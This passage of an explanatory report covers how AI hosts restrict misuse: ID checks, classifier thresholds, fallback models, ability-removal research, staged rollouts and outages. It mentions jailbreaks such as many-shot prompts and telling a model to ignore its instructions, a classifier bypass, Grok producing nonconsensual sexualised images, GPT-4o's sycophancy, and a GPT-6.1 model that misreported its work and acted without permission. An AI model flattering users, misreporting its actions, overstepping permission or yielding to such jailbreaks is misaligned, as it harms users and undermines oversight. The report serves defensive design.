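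The selfie check may also be unfair. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition programs and found that the rate of false matches often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100. The rate of false rejections usually varied by less than a factor of three. In an identity check, a false match lets an impostor use someone else's document, while a false rejection locks out the document's real owner. The larger disparity is therefore mainly a security problem, but even a threefold difference in false rejections would be unfair to the group rejected more often. Hosts should measure these rates for their own checks and have a person review failed ones.

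That review has to be quick to be of much use. EconoTimes reports that some Claude users couldn't change the type of document they had chosen when Anthropic asked for a second ID, and that Anthropic's support pages kept redirecting them. If half of the 19,800 people wrongly blocked in the earlier example appealed, and each appeal took ten minutes to review, 50 reviewers would each need 33 hours to handle them.

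## Restricting what the model will do

A host that can't tell dangerous users from harmless ones can still limit what the model does for everyone. The quickest ways to do this make the dangerous ability harder to use but leave it in the model. Removing it takes much longer and may not always be possible.

The times below are rough estimates for a host that has prepared each measure in advance.

| Measure | Time to apply | What it removes | What it leaves |
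|---|---|---|---|
| Disable a tool or feature | Seconds to minutes | Actions through that tool | Everything the model can put into words |
| Tighten rate or context limits | Seconds to minutes | High volume, very long tasks | Every ability, in smaller amounts |
| Add instructions to the model | Minutes to hours | Many careless or casual misuses | Misuse by people who can talk the model round |
| Make a classifier stricter | Minutes to hours | Borderline requests | Requests that the classifier badly misjudges |
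| Retrain a classifier | Days to weeks | A newly discovered kind of misuse | The ability itself, behind the classifier |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Some or most of the ability | Related skills, and whatever the training missed |

### Tools, limits and instructions

Tools can make a model much more capable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites a case in which tools and step-by-step reasoning, among other techniques, raised a model's score on a cybersecurity test by up to 20 times. However, a chat user who loses the code-execution tool can still ask for a program and run it on their own computer. Switching off the host's tools also does little to stop API customers, who often supply their own tools and use their own software to run the commands the model writes.

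Rate limits work best against misuse that needs many requests, and are almost useless when a single answer is dangerous enough. In one test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, an automated attacker gets 400 calls to make the model complete a task such as building ransomware. If the host allowed 20 requests an hour, the attacker would need 20 hours to make those calls from one account, but only one hour from 20 accounts.

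A context limit caps how much text the model can take in at once. It can hinder long automated tasks and "many-shot" jailbreaks, in which the user fills the prompt with examples of a model answering harmful questions. Shah and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that larger models are more vulnerable to these jailbreaks. The limit would also block legitimate uses, such as a lawyer loading a 400-page contract.

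The host can also edit the system prompt, the instructions that it places before the user's messages. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on harmful requests without a system prompt and with a near-final version of its chat app's prompt. With the prompt, the share of harmless responses rose from 96.3% to 98.5%. Refusals of sensitive but acceptable requests also rose, from 0.09% to 0.47%. Some of the difference may have another cause, because the model always reasoned before answering in the chat app test but only sometimes in the test without a prompt. Editing the prompt still looks like an easy way to reduce casual misuse. It is a weak defence against determined attackers, who sometimes succeed by telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions.

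### Grok's image restrictions

In January 2026, xAI restricted image editing in its chatbot Grok by feature, payment tier and region. The previous summer, the company had introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content, and people were using it to undress women and, in some cases, children in pictures, according to Desmarais (2026).

| Date | Restriction | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
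| January 9 | On the social network X, only paying subscribers could generate and edit images with Grok | Free image generation in the separate Grok app |
| January 14 | Grok's account on X could no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers | Other ways of reaching Grok |
| January 14 | On X, nobody could generate images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where this is illegal | Other places, and Grok outside X |

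Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports the gap on January 9, and a company statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW describes the later restrictions. The payment rule was meant to deter anonymous users, but it did not restrict what subscribers could make, so they could keep making the images for another five days.

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters then tested the chatbot. They uploaded photos of themselves and each other, fully clothed, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts between January 14 and 16, and with 29 of 43 on January 27 and 28, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. xAI may still have been introducing the new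 rules during the first tests, but this can't explain the results of the second. With so few prompts, the fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance.

The restrictions led Grok's public account on X to produce far fewer such images, which probably spared many victims from seeing them spread. But the reporters, who were in the United States and Britain, could still get them privately from the chatbot. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused all the same or nearly identical prompts, so it was clearly feasible to restrict the model's behaviour everywhere. Desmarais also reports a think tank's finding that most of the Grok content it analysed in mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. This is weaker evidence that the restrictions failed, since adult images aren't necessarily of real people or made without consent.

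xAI had mostly attached its rules to one product. A host that wants to stop a behaviour should apply the rule where all its products send their requests to the model, and then test each product separately.

### Classifier thresholds and the safety margin

A safety classifier can score each request, say from 0 to 1, on how likely it is to be harmful. The host blocks requests that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier stricter and only requires changing a setting.

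Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and the host lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5:

| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 900 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 4,995 of 999,000 | 29,970 of 999,000 |

The stricter setting stops 80 more harmful requests and 24,975 more harmless ones, or about 312 harmless requests for each extra harmful one. That could be worthwhile for a few days if the harmful requests are about building weapons, but hardly if they are for mild insults. Neither setting stops a jailbreak that disguises a harmful request so well that it scores 0.1.

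Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these additional blocked requests the *safety margin*, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin catches more harmful requests and gives the company some protection when a jailbreak works. A minor jailbreak, which is how Anthropic views Amazon's, unlocks only tasks in the margin. More serious jailbreaks unlock a particular harmful task or a whole class of them.

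Opus 5 has two stages of checks for cyber misuse. A *probe*, a small program that reads the model's internal activity while it works, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a larger classifier, which uses the probe's output to help decide whether to block the conversation. Shah and colleagues note that probes are fast, use little compute, and are easier to adjust on a running service than classifiers built from language models. But if a host makes the probe stricter in an emergency, the larger classifier has more conversations to check, so it needs spare computing capacity.

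Outside testers found these defences strong but imperfect. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty in which over 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. One firm spent about 100 hours on Opus 5 and completed one of the harmful tasks, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely.

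### Sending blocked requests to a weaker model

When a classifier blocks a Fable 5 request in Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers it instead. The app notifies the user and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, according to an Anthropic explanation quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research.

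A slightly worse answer is much better for a harmless user than no answer, so a company can more easily accept a wide safety margin. Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions. The rate varies widely between users, since a biologist would have triggered the fallback constantly and a novelist hardly ever.

Falling back to a second model protects against misuse only to the extent that the second model is less dangerous. Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws that Fable 5 found in Amazon's report, so sending such a request to Opus 4.8 achieves little unless that model's own safeguards block it. Fallback makes more sense for abilities that the weaker model lacks.

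Attackers also learn from the notice that the classifier has flagged their request, so they can reword it and try again. Shah and colleagues suggest that switching to a weaker model could let a company gather data on how malicious users behave, but only if those users don't react to the switch. An unannounced switch would be better for gathering this data, but it would mislead honest users about the quality of their answers. The notice seems the better choice for a service with many professional users.

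### Retraining the classifier

Changing a classifier's threshold can only make it stricter or more lenient overall, while retraining can teach it to recognise something new or to tell apart two kinds of request it used to confuse.

By June 30, 18 days after the government's order, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's bypass in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to this bypass, not to jailbreaks in general. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't say how many.

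The August update loosened the restrictions on Fable 5, cutting its biology fallbacks by about 85%. The broad original classifier had let Anthropic release the model weeks or months earlier than it otherwise could have. The company then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, with advice from internal and outside experts, and retrained it on new examples based on the revised rules.

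Anthropic expected most of the improvement to come in everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and in clinical work. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, by then Opus 5, so it remained unsuitable for professional drug research. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and research with both beneficial and harmful uses. Raising the old classifier's threshold instead would probably have let more of both through.

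Opus 5's cyber safeguards also show how much a company's choice of what to block matters. They resemble Fable 5's, but let anyone look for flaws in source code, the code programmers write. They still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers often have only the compiled version. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions than with Fable 5, which is separate from the 85% figure for biology. In Anthropic's tests, the Opus 5 classifiers caught nearly as large a share of harmful requests as Fable 5's.

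Neither change was made in an emergency. A host that needs protection immediately can tighten the threshold first and retrain the classifier afterwards, so harmless users face the extra false alarms for only a few weeks.

### One model with checks, or two versions

Classifiers leave the dangerous ability in the model, so a good enough jailbreak can still reach it. Shah and colleagues discuss building two versions of a model instead. The public uses one without the dangerous ability, and vetted users reach the full version through a separate, secured endpoint. Alternatively, everyone can use the full model, and the system checks a user's permission only when a request touches the dangerous ability. This gives more people access to the full model, but the system has to recognise such requests reliably.

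Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different checks, so they aren't two versions in this sense. Anthropic also planned to offer some biologists Fable 5 with its biology and chemistry classifiers off and its cyber classifiers on. Setting up such variants is fairly cheap because the company doesn't have to train another model for each group.

Two truly different versions would be safer in an emergency because the host could close the vetted endpoint without affecting the public. Officials would also have had much less reason to worry about the June bypass if Fable 5 had lacked Mythos 5's cyber abilities altogether.

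It is hard to make a version of a model that lacks certain abilities. Training a model to refuse is fairly simple, but Shah and colleagues cite evidence that much of this training's effect is on the first few words of the answer. If an attacker gets the model past those words, it may go on to help. Ideally, an ability would be removed so fully that restoring it would be about as hard as teaching it to a model that never had it. In 2025, Shah and colleagues considered full removal technically hard to achieve.

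### New ways to remove an ability

Leaving dangerous texts out of the training data works well, but the host has to train a separate model for each version it offers. Researchers have since tried to get several versions from one training run by storing dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that the host can remove.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes one such method, tested on biology. With strict separation, removing the part also removed the knowledge, but even the full version never became good at biology. With looser separation, the full version did better. Its "compute penalty" in biology was 30%, meaning roughly that it performed as if it had received 30% less training. The penalty was 3% in related subjects such as medicine and chemistry.

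*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. Texts on virology, for example, always train the virology module but only sometimes train the shared core. After training, the host can switch the module off. In tests with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, models with the relevant module switched off closely matched models trained without the relevant texts. A small amount of further training on the removed subject restored little of the ability, but the same training mostly reversed the effect of a method that tries to erase knowledge after training.

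Four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations. A host could therefore turn off virology for one customer and leave cybersecurity on, perhaps as quickly as changing a flag, without relying on a classifier to recognise virology questions. But the largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and Roland and colleagues don't know how the usual later stages of training would affect the separation.

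Both methods have to start before training begins. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for models that are already trained. It uses *mixture-of-experts* models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts, only a few of which process each piece of text. The researchers add eight new experts to every layer, train the new experts on hazardous texts and the original experts on ordinary texts, and teach the model to send hazardous material to the new experts. They then remove the new experts and clean up some of what is left.

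They measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing gives 25%:

| Model and subject | Original | New experts kept | New experts removed | Removed, after more ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 80.8% | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 61.9% | 29.6% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 71.0% | 33.6% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.5, cyber | 57.6% | 46.5% | 28.2% | 27.3% |
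| Intern-S2, cyber | 58.9% | 52.8% | 26.3% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 4, cyber | 50.8% | 38.9% | 29.4% | 34.0% |

The removal lasted better than with any of the nine older methods that Jin and colleagues tested. With the older method that worked best on Qwen3.5's biology knowledge, the model's biology score rose from 44.1% to 78.3% after the same further training. But Intern-S2 regained almost half of its lost biology knowledge, even though the researchers had left life-science material out of that training. Somebody deliberately teaching the model biology might restore more. For a hosted model, this is mainly a risk if the company lets customers fine-tune it.

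Vetted users would also lose some performance. The versions that kept the new experts initially scored between 2 and 22 percentage points below the originals, though most recovered much of this loss after further training.

### Do dangerous and useful abilities overlap too much?

One objection to removing dangerous knowledge from a model is that the same knowledge often has beneficial uses too. Vaccine researchers have to grow dangerous pathogens, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from snake venom. Roland and colleagues accept that when harmful and beneficial abilities overlap heavily, it may be impossible for any method to separate them cleanly.

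In biology, the damage so far looks real but limited. After Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology, the models' scores on a broad knowledge test fell by about 4 to 6 points. Ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall. A translator would barely notice this, but a hospital might, so it would need the full version or another way to get reliable medical answers.

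Cybersecurity is probably harder. Removing cyber knowledge lowered the three models' scores on the same broad test by less than 3 points. Gemma 4's score on maths word problems fell from 71.4% to 53.6%, but further training restored most of it. These results are encouraging, but the general tests didn't measure programming, which should overlap most with cybersecurity. Knowing facts about cyberattacks is also different from being able to carry them out.

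Anthropic's experience suggests that practical cyber skills come largely from general ability. Anthropic described its earlier models' skill at finding and exploiting software flaws as a by-product of making useful assistants. It experimented with reducing these skills while training Opus 4.7, according to its launch announcement. Opus 4.7 had weaker cyber skills than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so we can't tell from this difference how well the experiment worked.

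Opus 5 gives clearer evidence. Anthropic didn't deliberately train it on cyber tasks, yet in one test without safeguards it made some progress on 79.4% of the programs it attacked, close to Mythos 5's 80%. But it turned flaws into only 4 complete attacks, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. In a test on the Firefox browser, it produced working exploits in 131 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 22 for Opus 4.8. Leaving out specialised training may therefore limit a model's attack skills somewhat, but it hardly affects the ability to find flaws.

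A company might still be able to remove that ability on purpose, but doing so could easily make the model worse at helping ordinary programmers find and fix bugs. A classifier can be more selective. Opus 5's, for example, allows a search of source code but blocks the same search of a compiled program. For now, removal looks most promising for specialised knowledge that few customers need, such as parts of virology. Companies will probably need classifiers and vetted access to restrict cyber skills for some time.

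## Staged changes, rollback and the outages caused by fast global changes

A stricter classifier threshold or a new flag rule can reach every server within seconds, along with any mistake it contains. Companies usually limit the damage with a *staged rollout*, applying a change to a small share of traffic first and widening it only if nothing breaks. This suits routine changes but may be too slow when a host needs to cut somebody off.

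### How a staged rollout works

Cloudflare releases new software first to its own employees and then to a growing percentage of customers, starting with users of its free service, according to its *Code Orange* (2025). Before each release, the responsible team decides how to widen it, which measurements would show a problem, and how to undo it. If a stage fails, the system automatically restores the previous version.

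Suppose an AI company wants to introduce a retrained classifier this way. It gives the new classifier to 1% of users and picks another 1%, who keep the old one, as a comparison group. It has to compare the two groups over the same hours, because refusals might rise on Monday mornings anyway, when more people use the model for work. The company then waits, because a classifier that wrongly blocks long conversations may look fine for the first hour, before many conversations have become long. If the new group's refusals exceed the comparison group's by more than an agreed limit, say 20%, the system automatically restores the old classifier. Otherwise the company moves on to 10% of users, and later to everyone.

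### How many requests it takes to notice a fault

If each request has the same independent chance p of triggering a fault, the chance that the fault appears at least once in n requests is:

```
chance of seeing the fault = 1 - (1 - p)^n
```

If a fault affects each request with probability p, all n requests avoid it with probability (1 - p)^n. If it affects 1 in 10,000 requests, the chance of seeing it in 10,000 requests is only 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 30,000 requests, or roughly 3/p in general.

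For a service with 10 million requests a day, the same fault would take this long to appear:

| Share of traffic | Requests per hour | Chance of seeing the fault within an hour | Time for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 417 | 4% | 72 hours |
| 1% | 4,167 | 34% | 7 hours |
| 10% | 41,667 | 98% | 43 minutes |
| 100% | 416,667 | Nearly 100% | 4 minutes |

A small first stage is therefore slow to reveal rare faults, but it greatly reduces the damage a severe fault does while staff react. If a change breaks every request it affects, and staff need 30 minutes to notice and undo it, about 2,100 requests fail with the change on 1% of traffic and about 208,000 with it on all traffic.

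A fault can occur during a staged rollout without being recognised, because other failures can hide it. If 1 in 1,000 requests fails for other reasons, 30,000 requests will include about 30 ordinary failures, give or take five or six. A fault that affects 1 in 10,000 requests would add only three, which nobody would notice. A million requests would include about 1,000 ordinary failures, give or take 32, and the fault would add 100, which is hard to attribute to chance. A fault that only makes answers slightly worse may not produce any errors to count.

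### What it takes to return to an earlier model

Undoing a flag rule or a threshold usually means restoring a small file. Returning to an earlier model takes more preparation.

To roll back, the host first needs a stored copy of the old model and its system prompt, settings and classifiers. Companies regularly take old models out of service. For example, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February, with no immediate change to the API. It had already withdrawn GPT-4o once and brought it back after some subscribers asked for more time, so a retired model may still be recoverable. But a host that wants a model as an emergency replacement should keep it ready to run.

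Rolling back also requires servers to run the old model. Suppose the current model occupies 1,000 servers and the host has 50 spare. The host can load the old model on those 50, move 5% of the traffic to them, and repeat with the 50 servers this frees. Moving all the traffic takes 20 rounds, or 6 hours and 40 minutes if each round takes 20 minutes. With 250 spare servers, it would take four rounds, or 80 minutes. Idle servers that can run a large model are expensive, so most hosts will probably keep fewer than they would like in an emergency.

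Prompts and tools may not suit both a new model and the older one it replaces. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code to keep answers short, because its new Opus 4.7 model wrote too much. The instruction also reached two older models. A later test found that it lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic has since told its developers to apply model-specific changes only to the intended model. A host that returns to an older model should also restore the old prompt. Customers' agents can also break if they rely on a tool that the older model can't use.

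Finally, the older version has to be safe itself, because undoing a release also undoes its fixes. If Anthropic had a problem with the classifier it trained in June and went back to the previous one, Amazon's bypass would work again. A host should therefore record each stored version's known weaknesses, since the most recent version isn't always the best one to return to.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

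In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, which could be dangerous for somebody in a mental health crisis.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. It monitored the results over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version. That took around 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. According to The Decoder (2025), free users got the old version back first, overnight, and paying users were due to get it later on Tuesday.

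The prompt quickly fixed part of the problem, which made the slower remedy less urgent. Detecting the problem took longer than either remedy, and everyone had the faulty model for about two days before OpenAI acted.

OpenAI had tested the update beforehand on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later said this was the wrong decision.

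A larger trial might well have misled OpenAI in the same way. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and it used the same kind of ratings to judge the trial. A model that had learned to please users would therefore do well. The formula above gives the chance that a fault appears, but detecting the fault also depends on measuring the right thing.

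OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch, even when the evidence was hard to quantify. In September 2026 it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. Because OpenAI caught these problems before release, it did not have to roll the model back.

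### Three reversals in Claude Code

The short-answer instruction was one of three changes to Claude Code that Anthropic had to reverse or fix in April 2026, none of which affected the API.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to give faster answers | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug that kept clearing it | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
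| Instruction to write shorter answers | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

The changes were fairly easy to undo but hard to find. Each one affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so together the complaints looked like a vague general decline. At first Anthropic couldn't reproduce the problems in its own use or its tests. Two unrelated experiments made the second bug even harder to find, and one of them hid it in most sessions. InfoQ reported that the previous summer's server faults had also looked like normal variation at first.

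Staged rollouts have a drawback that companies may overlook. When a dozen changes are at different stages, two users of the "same" model may be using quite different systems. A host can reduce the confusion by recording which changes applied to each request and sorting complaints by change. Anthropic's remedies include longer waiting periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable, and a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

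### Four outages at three companies

A bad configuration file can stop a service in seconds, whereas the sycophancy spread over a day and did its damage gradually. The operators themselves reported the times below.

| Outage | Spread of the change | Main fault reversed after | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 19, 2024 | To computers that were online during a 78-minute window | 78 minutes | About 99% after 10 days |
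| Google Cloud, June 12, 2025 | Seconds | 40 minutes | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes in one large region, longer for some products |
| Cloudflare, November 18, 2025 | Seconds | About 3 hours | 5 hours 38 minutes |
| Cloudflare, December 5, 2025 | About a minute | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |

The security company CrowdStrike runs a program called a sensor on its customers' computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released new versions of the sensor in stages, starting with its own staff. It did not stage the data defining which suspicious behaviour the sensor should look for, because that data was meant to help it respond quickly to new attacks.

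In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a type of detection designed to use 21 pieces of information, but the sensor supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for almost five months. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the tests and the first few updates accepted any value for the 21st item, so the sensor never read it. One of the July updates required a specific value. The sensor tried to read it from beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed. The program CrowdStrike used to check updates before release was also written as if the sensor supplied 21 items.

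Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*). Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not repair the others. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages, waiting after each one, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. It also made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it.

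**Google Cloud.** Google's Service Control system checks whether each API request is authorised and within the customer's quota. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from Google customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's report. On May 29 Google added new code to Service Control and rolled it out one region at a time. The code had a bug, but only a certain kind of policy could trigger it, and no such policy existed yet. In the formula, p was zero, so even a year-long rollout would not have revealed the bug.

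Two weeks later somebody added a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied it around the world, and Service Control began crashing repeatedly in every region. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. They had a "red button" for switching off the faulty code, but preparing it took until about minute 25 and applying it took until minute 40. In the largest regions, so many servers then restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all depended on. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) records nearly three hours of disruption to GitLab's own services.

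Google promised to distribute global data gradually, put changes to critical software behind flags that are off by default, and make restarting servers wait for random, increasing periods before retrying.

Cloudflare's software uses a file of traffic features to recognise bots, and the company produces a new one every few minutes. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes how a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicates. The file normally had about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200. The software crashed, and most of Cloudflare's core traffic stopped.

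Cloudflare was introducing the permissions change gradually, but the file went everywhere at once. For a while, the company produced either a good or a bad file depending on which part of the database it used, so its network kept failing and recovering. Its status page, which it hosts elsewhere, also went down by coincidence. Engineers suspected an attack, which delayed them. An older version of the software kept running with the bad file but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked many real people.

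Seventeen days later, in December, Cloudflare was gradually rolling out urgent protection against a serious vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool did not work with the change, so engineers turned the tool off, which looked harmless. To do so, they used a fast emergency switch that acted on the whole network. They had used the switch before, but never on this type of rule, and it triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. Websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors, according to Cloudflare (2025).

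AI services have had similar trouble. On February 27, 2026, a configuration change reduced the capacity of the safety filter that all Gemini models share. Google Cloud (2026) reported that customers using the models through its cloud saw more errors for almost two hours. They received overload errors, which suggests that requests the filter couldn't check generally failed. Blocking unchecked requests is probably the right choice for a safety filter, but it means that one bad setting can disrupt every model that depends on the filter.

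### Why emergency restrictions conflict with staging

A host that finds someone using its model to attack hospitals cannot take a day to expand a restriction from 1% of traffic to 10%. But companies have caused outages by sending a change everywhere in seconds.

A restriction that applies to few users can still cause a widespread outage, because every server has to read it. A rule that removes one customer in Norway could crash the software that checks permissions for everyone, much as a single policy with blank fields did at Google. The damage from such a crash depends on how many servers have loaded the rule, however few people it targets.

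Suppose attackers send 500 harmful requests an hour, and a one-hour staged rollout of a restriction would let through about half of them, or 250. Suppose also that applying the restriction everywhere at once has a 1% chance of causing a 40-minute outage. For a service with 10 million requests a day, the outage would stop about 278,000 requests, so the expected loss is about 2,780 requests. Staging is better only if a harmful request does less than about 11 times as much damage as a failed ordinary one. Applying the restriction everywhere at once is therefore clearly better for blocking help with a cyberattack on a hospital, but not for blocking rude jokes. This calculation doesn't account for failed requests that may also matter a great deal, such as a doctor's.

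The host often doesn't have to choose between seconds and hours, though. The faults that took down these networks were severe, and severe faults show up quickly. Cloudflare's December change broke about 28% of traffic. On a random sample of that traffic, ten requests would have been enough for a 96% chance of seeing an error:

```
1 - (1 - 0.28)^10 = 0.96
```

In the actual outage, automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after it deployed the change. A host with alerts that fast could apply an emergency restriction to a few servers, wait three minutes, and then send it to the rest. This would add three minutes to the time to restrict, which is an acceptable delay in most emergencies. A trial this short won't catch a fault that affects 1 in 10,000 requests, but a fault that rare is unlikely to take down the service, and staff can look for it afterwards.

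An emergency restriction also needs a different order of stages. Companies normally start with employees or free users, where a failure does the least harm. In an emergency, it makes more sense to start with some of the servers the attackers are using, so that the first stage already does some good.

There is much less conflict when the host lifts a restriction, because it can usually take hours or days to restore access. Restoring access gradually also prevents everyone from coming back at once. After Cloudflare repaired its network in November, a backlog of people trying to log in made its control panel hard to reach for another 50 minutes.

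### Making fast changes less dangerous

**Switches tested in advance.** Google's red button and Cloudflare's emergency switch both existed before they were needed, but Google's took about 15 minutes to get ready after engineers had found the cause of the outage, and Cloudflare's caused its outage. A host should therefore test its switches at full scale, try each one on every kind of thing it might have to turn off, such as a model, a tool, a customer or a fine-tuned version, and time how long it takes. If the switches work reliably, staff in an emergency only have to change a value in a rule that the servers have already loaded, which is much safer than writing a new rule.

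**Regions and cells.** A *cell* is a separate copy of a service that handles only some of the customers. If an update breaks one cell, the others keep working. Cloudflare says it has split the system that runs its customers' programs into several cells, including one only for free users, and updates the least critical ones first. An AI company could also use cells to restrict a model selectively, for example by moving suspicious accounts into one cell with strict rules. But cells help only if they are separate in practice. Google ran Service Control region by region, and all the regions failed together because they shared policy data.

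CrowdStrike's checking program failed because it relied on the same wrong assumption as the people who wrote the update. A better check, before a new rule spreads, is to load it into a copy of the software that will use it and send that copy recorded requests. For a restriction, the host can also count how many of those requests the rule would refuse. If engineers expect a rule to affect 0.2% of requests and it would refuse 40%, they have probably made a typing error. This check takes a minute or two and catches bad targeting as well as crashes.

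Cloudflare's software now rejects a configuration it can't read and keeps using the last good one. If it has no good configuration, it allows or refuses traffic depending on which is better for that product. Google plans to have Service Control let requests through when one of its checks fails.

This suits most cloud customers. At an AI company, though, old rules or checks that fail open can leave attackers with access, so the most dangerous capabilities should fail closed. The host also needs to alert staff when servers reject a restriction.

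Emergency access is more reliable when it doesn't depend on the system that might fail. During Cloudflare's November outage, many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare product that had also failed. People already logged in to Cloudflare Access, which controls who can reach a company's internal applications, stayed logged in, but changes to its settings failed or spread very slowly. A company might therefore have been unable to remove an intruder that morning. Cloudflare's security systems also kept some of its own engineers from the tools they needed.

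By spring 2026 Cloudflare had set up backup ways to reach 18 key services, and more than 200 staff had practised using them. Previously, only a handful of people could use its emergency access. Giving more people access makes it more likely that one of them will be awake when an outage starts, but it also gives attackers more people to target. An AI host could reduce that risk by letting most of these people restrict a model but not restore it. An attacker who stole such an account could then cause an outage but not unlock anything dangerous.

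The host also needs a way to tell customers what is happening. In June 2025, Google took about an hour to post its first notice because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud, so they lost it along with the service it monitored.

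## Models served by cloud partners, resellers and customers

An emergency switch works only on servers that the person pressing it controls. Anthropic can change a rule on its own servers in seconds, but many customers reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, through somebody else's app, or on a government network that Anthropic can't connect to. The further the model is from its developer, the less the developer can see and the more it has to ask of others. Contracts vary, but the usual division looks like this:

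| Arrangement | What the developer can see | What it can withdraw alone | Whom it must ask for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own service | Accounts, and any requests it keeps | Any account, model or feature | Nobody |
| Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud | Whatever the contract passes on | Future models and updates | The cloud company |
| App built on the model | The app's traffic, and its users if the app labels them | The app's access, or one labelled user's | The app's owner, for unlabelled users |
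| Reseller | Traffic from the reseller's key | The whole key | The reseller, for a single customer |
| Isolated government network | Nothing directly | Future updates | The government and its cloud provider |
| Weights held by a customer | What the customer reports | Future versions | The customer, or a court |

### Amazon, Google and Microsoft

In June, Anthropic had to ask Amazon to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Amazon posted its notice 36 minutes after Anthropic announced the suspension. Amazon can also restrict access more selectively, because Bedrock, its service for hosted models, controls access by account, role and region, according to Ansari. Amazon's documented procedure for retiring a service is to notify customers and help them move, which suits a planned retirement better than an emergency.

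Ansari left Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service out of the survey because it is essentially OpenAI's product with Microsoft's access controls, private networking and encryption options. Since Microsoft controls access, OpenAI would presumably need its help to remove a single Azure customer. Microsoft can act alone, as it did when it disabled services for the Israeli military unit.

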